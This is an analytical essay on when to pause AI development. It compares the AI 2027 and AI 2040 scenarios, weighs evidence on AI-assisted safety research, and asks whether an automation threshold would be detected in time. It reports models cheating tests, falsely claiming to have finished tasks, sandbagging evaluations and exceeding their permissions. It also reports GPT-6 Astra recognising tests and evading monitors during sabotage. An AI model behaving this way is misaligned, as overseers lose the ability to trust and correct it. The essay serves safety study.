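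The American government forces OpenBrain's five closest American competitors to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for DeepCent. The Chinese government now wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Officials on both sides have worked out ways to verify compliance, but the governments reach no agreement because neither wants to be seen giving in. American cyberattacks later slow China's progress by 40 per cent.

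Meanwhile, hundreds of researchers use Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor by January 2028. Three months later, OpenBrain has superintelligence. Some of the people responsible for safety beg for more time, but the company continues because DeepCent is close behind. The American and Chinese AIs eventually negotiate a peace between their countries. A committee of officials and executives now controls superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues think it could give up that power or keep it for good.

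The vote therefore delays superintelligence by four months. That is enough time in the story because OpenBrain's researchers find a working training method almost as soon as they look for one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their alignment assumptions optimistic and don't recommend this course. They also found the slowdown ending harder to write than the race ending, because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point.

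Kokotajlo was blunter about this in a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He expects developers to have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design. A misaligned model that understands its situation may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on seeing a problem and fixing it.

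OpenBrain is also lucky that Agent-4 lets itself be switched off. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up by other writers, drops that assumption. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only one month behind, which is closer to the real industry. A company in that position would have half as long to investigate before a competitor overtook it, and its model might be working against it the whole time.

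### A deal in 2029

In *AI 2040*, governments act before AI research is automated. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it would in real life. This assumption gives the scenario's plan a large advantage.

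The story begins with a series of alarming new models. American officials decide that events are out of control but worry that China would overtake the United States if they slowed down alone. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts, partly because it also fears losing control and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

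Each country then has to find the other's chips. The largest data centres are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Sales records would lead inspectors to most of the remaining chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The two countries would move these to licensed data centres that both could audit.

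The monitoring equipment for those data centres would take a year or two to develop, so the two governments first halt all new training for about a year and check that chips are only running existing models. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic review, describes this as a crude, hurried stopgap that the governments later turn into a lasting system.

From the early 2030s, companies can train stronger models again, up to a limit that both countries raise together by the same amount. Companies must publish their training methods and research findings, but their customers' conversations stay private. Publication exposes dangerous methods quickly and lets companies in other countries catch up, so no single company or government gets far ahead.

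Governments would still disagree about what was dangerous. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release. This would be worth a lot of money, but inspectors rely on safety tests done before release, which would be useless if a model later gained new abilities. Chinese regulators think the discovery is fine, while American regulators and outside assessors find it alarming. A dispute like this could stall or break a real agreement, and a shared limit offers no obvious way to settle it.

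In the scenario, AI reaches top-expert level in the mid-2030s, and the two countries hold it there for about five years. Companies run enormous numbers of these models in guarded data centres, under constant monitoring, and put many of them to work on alignment. Researchers solve alignment by about 2040, though the hold could have continued indefinitely if they hadn't. Governments then give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence arrives that year, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the deal.

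The AI Futures Project's Plan A therefore consists of an early pause, several years of pacing, and then a long late pause.

| Scenario | AI when the slowdown begins | Who slows down | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Better than any person at AI research | One American company | 4 months |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Not yet able to automate AI research | The United States and China, then other countries | 10 years |

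Most of the difference in delay comes from China's agreement to slow down, since OpenBrain had to hurry only because DeepCent hadn't stopped.

Life would still change quickly during this slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario the American economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Alexander offers this as an answer to people who think slowing AI means giving up its benefits. He would rather have a cure for cancer in 2035 than machines consuming the solar system in 2033.

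### The odds

AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares following the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

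A co-author was more hopeful and gave a well-run ten-year slowdown a 95 per cent chance of a great future. Both numbers are personal judgements, and the difference between them shows that the scenario's detail doesn't make its success easier to estimate.

The date of the deal may also be optimistic. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that estimate, a deal in 2029 is as likely as not to come too late for an early pause, in which case the first halt would have to begin during an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. By December, Lifland and the AI Futures Project wanted American companies to stop immediately.

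### Why the plan allows stronger models

The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, a full stop called Plan S. In the version Lifland finds most attractive, developers would stop making AI more capable for at least three to five years, then move towards top-expert-level AI and superintelligence much more slowly than under Plan A.

Lifland thinks Plan S would be much better than leaving companies to race, but prefers Plan A because he worries that any agreement might not hold. He guesses that an international deal has a 35 to 40 per cent chance of dissolving or becoming much less effective within five years. If that happened after three years, researchers would have done far more work under Plan A than under Plan S, because they would have had steadily better AI to work with. Lifland also suspects that better AI would help people build technology that makes the deal more stable, though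 he isn't confident of this.

His estimate is also a problem for Plan A, which needs the deal to last ten years so that researchers can finish their work. If the risk stayed the same each year, the chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken in that time would be about 60 per cent. This makes the useful research in the early years more valuable, but it also means that the deal might well collapse at a time when many companies had top-expert-level AI and far more chips than in 2029.

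Secret projects are the other reason not to wait too long. A government could hide 1.5 per cent of its chips and use them to train a dangerous model. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that it would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion. The danger would therefore be small for most of Plan A but would grow during a stop lasting several decades.

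The AI Futures Project would switch to Plan S if it thought the deal was stable and that stronger models would either do little for safety research or add more danger than their help justified. Lifland says that if the deal were very unlikely to break down, the two plans would be close and Plan S might be better. He would still want superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous. A co-author told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

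### If China does not agree

The lettered plans follow the series that Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, set out in 2025. The time for safety work shrinks from about ten years in his Plan A to a few months in his Plan C. In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest in preventing misalignment, and a small team inside it works on the problem with a limited share of the company's computing power.

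In *AI 2040*, Plan B is the fallback if China won't make a deal. *AI 2040 Plan S Shut It All Down*, a podcast episode on the scenario, summarises Plan B as fighting China, including through sabotage. The summary is secondhand, but it fits Lifland's December proposal that the United States look for ways to slow China down if talks fail. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows roughly what this might involve, with American cyberattacks lengthening OpenBrain's lead and the world coming close to war.

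OpenBrain begins that ending in Plan C, at the low end of Greenblatt's range of two to nine months, and gets more time only because the government intervenes. Plan C may also be the plan that Greenblatt and Larsen most expect somebody to need. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the technical roadmap they wrote to accompany the scenario describes what a responsible company should do in a Plan C world, where governments have not agreed on anything.

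### Critics who want a longer stop

People who favour Plan S object most to the hold at top-expert level. One wrote that he wasn't sure even the best versions of the plan's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe with such capable models, and he didn't believe dozens of companies would apply them consistently for years. He also thought the benefit would be small, because the tasks AI does well are not the ones holding back alignment research.

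Another argued that Plan S is much easier to achieve because it has a simple rule that nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to keep making difficult judgements about which models are safe while the whole industry keeps its momentum. The world has already held back human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power with simpler rules. This is a strong objection, because Lifland himself concedes that Plan S is harder to get wrong at the start and that a misjudgement under Plan A could let developers go too fast. He replies that anyone who wants to resume development after a full stop will eventually need the same judgement.

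A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to publishing AI research. Like Scher and colleagues, he expects more efficient methods to undermine limits on chips, and he thinks people could eventually build superintelligence on modest hardware. He would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge and, ideally, close the labs. One of the authors replied that such restrictions would leave the public less able to judge whether models were safe. Another reader pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an efficient secret method, each could run it without the other finding out. If such a method exists, publication and secrecy therefore both have serious drawbacks. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by having regulators ban dangerous lines of research once they become visible.

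Other critics wanted a pause of more than 25 years, partly to give people time to make themselves more intelligent. One compared today's understanding of alignment to the ancient Greeks' ability to land on the moon. The author who answered him doubted that such enhancement could reach most of the population within 30 years, and thought better public debate and lie detectors might prepare the world as well. But if alignment is as hard as the critic believes, five years of work by top-expert-level AI might not solve it, and the hold in Plan A would have to last far longer than planned.

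One reader of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a post that supports the American government trying to carry out Plan A, objected to the plan's outcome. The reader called handing control to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent" and thought recent political momentum favoured Plan S.

### Would governments do it?

Many readers who admired the plan doubted that politicians would follow it. The story assumes a wise American president, and the companies with the most to lose would fight the deal. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that politicians do not yet take the danger very seriously and that reaching a nuclear agreement took a long time. It still expects, with low confidence, roughly enough warning signs to frighten governments into something like Plan A. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint published, but says its weakest point is people's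 conduct, which chip inspections cannot check.

The policy researcher Séb Krier attacked Plan A as central planning that would in effect nationalise the industry. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the deal creates no central planner. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the plan would reduce the labs' profits without the state taking over the labs.

Role-playing games offer a little evidence about what people might choose. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 of them when they wrote *AI 2027*. A participant in two of the group's later games described the results. In the first, a competent American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and fearful one, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought the results differed because China had less leverage than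 the United States. But the organisers had decided in advance which government would want to slow down, so neither game shows that a real government would. Another player complained that the outcome depended too much on quick decisions by the person running the game.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. These patterns are useful for designing policies, but they are not a count of when players chose to slow down. The RAND research institute has run exercises in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers after an AI crisis, discuss the options and recommend a response. Since each exercise starts with an emergency, it can test how officials behave once the danger is obvious, but it can't show whether they would have stopped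 a year earlier, as Plan A would require.

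## How much do more capable models help safety research?

Most arguments for waiting to pause assume that safety researchers will get far more done once they have better models. Bostrom's late pause relies on a burst of safety progress after AGI, and *AI 2040* keeps top-expert-level AI running for five years, largely to work on alignment. Neither plan is based on a measurement of how much AI helps.

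Better models could help safety research in two ways. They can do research work such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas, which is what safety uplift measures. Researchers can also study the models themselves, and a stronger model may have faults that a weaker one lacks. These benefits may not grow together, because a model could be an excellent assistant and still be very hard to study.

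### AI agents as safety researchers

The best evidence that AI can already do useful safety research comes from an experiment in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix one fault at a time in a small language model. They chose ten faults that already had good tests, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

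Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. It could see how the other agents' methods had done and borrow from them, and it repeated the process for up to two days. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

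If a model answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents worked on three to five tests at once, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also threw out methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

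For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

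Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents kept trying. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and money, might have had better ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work. People would define a fault and build the tests, agents would search through methods at about $4 an hour (the people earned $150 an hour), and people would refine whatever looked promising.

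In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues told the agents to start from one of the human ideas. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so agents may not need much guidance on problems with good tests.

They also tried a task closer to what a company would face near the threshold, when it has to use an existing model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. But the audit covered only those ten faults, so it provides little evidence about whether the model had others.

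Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

An earlier Anthropic project supports the same conclusion. According to gentic.news, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in a safety research problem, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents' work cost around $18,000. Here too, the agents had a numerical score to improve.

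### Research without a score to improve

AI does much worse when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

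The graders rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken chip servers, which most of the study's co-authors had not expected. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and stuck with dull ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few ways of solving its problem, failed, and concluded that no such solution existed, which one grader called "a huge leap".

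The agents consulted automated reviewers many times, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same weaknesses. But the sample is very small, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. GPT-6 Astra came out a few weeks later and might do better.

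OpenAI's figures fall somewhere between these two experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

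The 3.1 figure does not measure uplift, because an agent's day is not worth a researcher's day. The figures also cover OpenAI's whole research staff, so they show that AI is helping people there do research, but not whether it helps safety researchers as much as their colleagues.

### Does AI help capabilities research more?

Dickens thinks it does, because AI learns fastest where success is easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It is by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute.

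Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, test it, change something and try again, and the test results are usually a fair guide to whether it has improved. Safety researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about how the model would act. Experts often get such judgements wrong. An AI trained on human approval of its work learns to produce research that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss.

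When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases. People can usually catch such behaviour today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect catching it to become more difficult as the tasks get harder.

They also worry about how people would combine the results. Suppose, for illustration, that ten AI-written papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten relied on the same assumption, it could be as high as 20 per cent. Copies of one model, with the same training, are quite likely to share assumptions. Physicists abandoned the ether because experiments kept contradicting it, but in alignment the experiment that exposes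 the error might be the release of a dangerous AI.

How much this slows safety work depends on how much of the work is easy to check. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the overall uplift is

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, and can do half of safety research but 80 per cent of capabilities research, then safety research goes about 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research about 3.6 times as fast. I have no measured value for either share, so the example only shows how the gap could arise. But for safety research as a whole to go five times faster, AI must take over at least 80 per cent of it, however fast the AI works. That would have to include much of the work that is hard to check, unless researchers found ways to turn it into work with clear tests.

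The evidence for the argument is mixed. The agents did well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where they had scores to improve, and badly in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where they didn't. That supports the claim that AI is better at measurable work, but it doesn't show that safety research suffers more, because the agents in the second study failed at both questions they were given. One came from researchers at the AI Security Institute, who were investigating how well people can control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was an ordinary machine-learning problem, how to detect that new data differ from what a model expects. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

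Not all safety work is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues picked ten important faults that researchers can test for. Much of computer security and the monitoring of AI agents is engineering, which the agents in both experiments handled well. AI's judgement may also be improving. According to the gentic.news summary, Anthropic's best model in November 2025 chose a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64 per cent of the time.

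Even so, Chen and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic, think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some of the worst faults may appear only when an AI works for days, so each test for them would be slow and expensive. OpenAI likewise says it can't assume safety will keep pace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. The argument that it helps them less is plausible but, at the end of 2026, largely untested.

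### Are stronger models easier to learn from?

Amodei's "gold mine" refers to the other benefit, having better models to study. Some faults can't be studied until a model is capable enough to have them. Chen and colleagues point out that there may be no test for a fault that is rare or harmless in a weak model but could be dangerous in a stronger one. Researchers learned a lot from the attack on Hugging Face about how large groups of agents behave, and they could not have learned it from the models of 2023.

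But stronger models may also be harder to check. Researchers check a model mainly by testing its behaviour and reading its chain of thought. Both methods worked less well on GPT-6 Astra, which often recognised tests and wrote less in its chain of thought when watched. Rodriguez adds that researchers have caught other models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good result would have stopped their release.

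OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being noticed, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does.

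By OpenAI's other measures, Astra behaves better than Sol. The company built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model given a very hard task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in this test Sol attacked targets outside its permission 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

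Astra is probably both somewhat safer and somewhat better at noticing when it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside Astra's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. Researchers could study the failures behind Sol's 48 per cent to find their causes, but Astra's zero leaves them no failures to examine and provides little reassurance.

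Losing readable reasoning could be serious. One expert told Fortune (2026) that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

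This suggests that as models become more capable, they may become more useful to study for a while and then less useful. Bowkis and colleagues note that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. People who pause late could still study these older models, but what they learned might not apply to newer ones. They would also need better ways of looking inside models as soon as the pause began, and researchers could develop some of those now. The evidence doesn't show that each new model will be harder to study than the last, because it is mostly about one model from one company, and developers could choose designs and training methods that keep a model's reasoning readable.

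### Estimating what a pause is worth

Someone who expects a higher uplift later still has to consider whether a later pause will happen. A simple estimate multiplies three things:

value of a pause ≈ chance that it happens × its length × safety uplift

If, for illustration, AI multiplies safety researchers' output by 1.3 now and by 5 later, a 12-month pause would produce the equivalent of 15.6 months of unassisted safety work now or 60 months later. The late pause would produce more safety work in expectation unless it were less than about a quarter (15.6/60) as likely to happen as the early one. If an early pause had a 20 per cent chance, a late one would need a chance of only a little over 5 per cent to be worth as much.

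The answer depends a lot on the late uplift and the length of the late pause. Each row below compares a late pause with the same 12-month early pause.

| Uplift in the late pause | Length of the late pause | Unassisted months of work | Chance the late pause needs, relative to the early one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 60 | 26% |
| 3 | 12 months | 36 | 43% |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 | 65% |
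| 5 | 6 months | 30 | 52% |
| 5 | 3 months | 15 | 104% |

If the late pause lasted only three months, even an uplift of 5 would not quite make up for its short length. The case for waiting therefore depends on both a high uplift and a reasonably long late pause, and neither is certain.

The formula leaves out the risk of a catastrophe before or during the late pause, a risk that counts against waiting. It also assumes that only one of the two pauses happens, although an early pause might make a later one more or less likely.

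The formula assumes that a month of work is worth the same whenever it happens. Work on the models that will be dangerous could be worth much more, as advocates of waiting say. But a year of research with fivefold help isn't the same as five years of research, because some experiments take a fixed time to run, some ideas depend on earlier ones, and people have to check what the AI produces. An AI-written result that wrongly convinces a company its model is safe could be worse than no research at all, which would make the uplift in the formula negative.

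The uplift in an early pause might also rise above 1.3. Researchers would have a year to learn how to use the models they already had, and the way OpenAI's researchers use agents changed enormously in the first eight months of 2026. If the early uplift averaged 2, a 12-month late pause with an uplift of 5 would need to be 40 per cent as likely as the early pause to match its expected benefit, rather than 26 per cent.

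### How to measure safety uplift

The most useful measurement would compare safety and capabilities research directly. Chan and colleagues suggest giving AI systems matched sets of tasks from both kinds of research and seeing where they improve faster. They also propose trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. For each task, a company could randomly choose which of its safety researchers and which of its capabilities researchers may use AI, and repeat the trial with each new model. If AI's help with safety research rose steadily and kept up with its help with capabilities research, the case for waiting to pause would be much stronger.

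Staff surveys would be easier to run but less reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Trials also need work that is hard to check, or they will measure only the part of safety research where AI already does well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have learned about. The researchers know how those projects turned out, so they can see whether an AI reaches the right conclusion and whether people notice when it doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues' method would also work if it used more papers, newer models and graders who don't know which papers an AI wrote.

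In experiments that teams have already run, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it. Repeating this with successive models, and recording how often and how quickly the second group succeeds, would show whether methods for examining models are keeping up with the models.

Outsiders can only partly measure how much AI helps safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it takes evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI already records how often its agents succeed and how often people have to step in, so it could publish those figures separately for its safety teams.

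## Would the threshold be noticed, and could development stop in time?

A pause at the threshold works only if people see the threshold coming and can stop in time, so measurements from inside the companies matter here too. Events in 2026 give some evidence about both conditions.

### Signs that AI is taking over AI research

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

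In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. When a model can do most of the tasks in a test, the test shows that the model has passed a certain level but not by how much. The measure therefore became imprecise just as a pause at the threshold began to depend on it.

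Anthropic instead tracks its own work with an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put that share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is too high if Claude overrates Claude's work.

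An index like this could give very little warning. An S-shaped curve through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August would pass 50 per cent in October and 90 per cent early in 2027. Two points are too few for a forecast, and the last tenth of the work may be by far the hardest. But shares of this kind often rise fastest in the middle, so a company that planned to stop at 50 per cent might have only a few months between seeing 26 per cent and seeing 90 per cent.

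Output is easier to measure, but the results are harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports a fivefold rise in code commits per engineer in six months, and also warns that more code isn't necessarily better code.

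Asking staff works even less well. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

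### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark results, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

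The result depends heavily on the method. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a lower figure with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

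| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models as well | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

The 12-fold figure from the staff polls does not belong in the table because it is about individual work, and METR regarded it as very weak evidence about the speed of the whole company.

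METR's estimate of a doubling could be too high. The index covers tasks with clear answers, where AI does best, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could also soon be out of date if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. On the fourth, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

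People outside the company would have had trouble seeing any of this in time. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The results from unreleased models rule that out. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

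Even people with inside access disagreed about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read METR's November report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

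A rule requiring Anthropic to stop at exactly twice its former speed would therefore have been nearly impossible to apply in October, because the uncertainty in the estimate was much larger than the difference between 1.9 and 2. A company that wanted to keep going could have chosen a method that put it below the threshold without saying anything false.

A rule to pause only at full automation would be easier to apply, but the pause could come too late. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company's argument had not accounted for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He summarised METR's view as follows: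 AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, but development could by default accelerate further.

Most of the evidence remains secret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but this secrecy means an outside evaluator may have to warn governments without being able to tell the public why. This would be less of a problem if a regulator could read the full report.

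### How much time a takeoff would leave

In the default path of *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China make no deal, superintelligence arrives only two months after top-expert-level AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it arrives about three months after an AI that is better than any human AI researcher. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, allows a year or two for the change from a basically normal world to one controlled by a superintelligence, and thinks even a nimble and competent government would struggle to respond in that time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

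Slower outcomes are also possible. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Companies can speed up progress by moving computing power into this training, but only until they have little left to move. METR's figures for Anthropic up to October don't show this slowdown.

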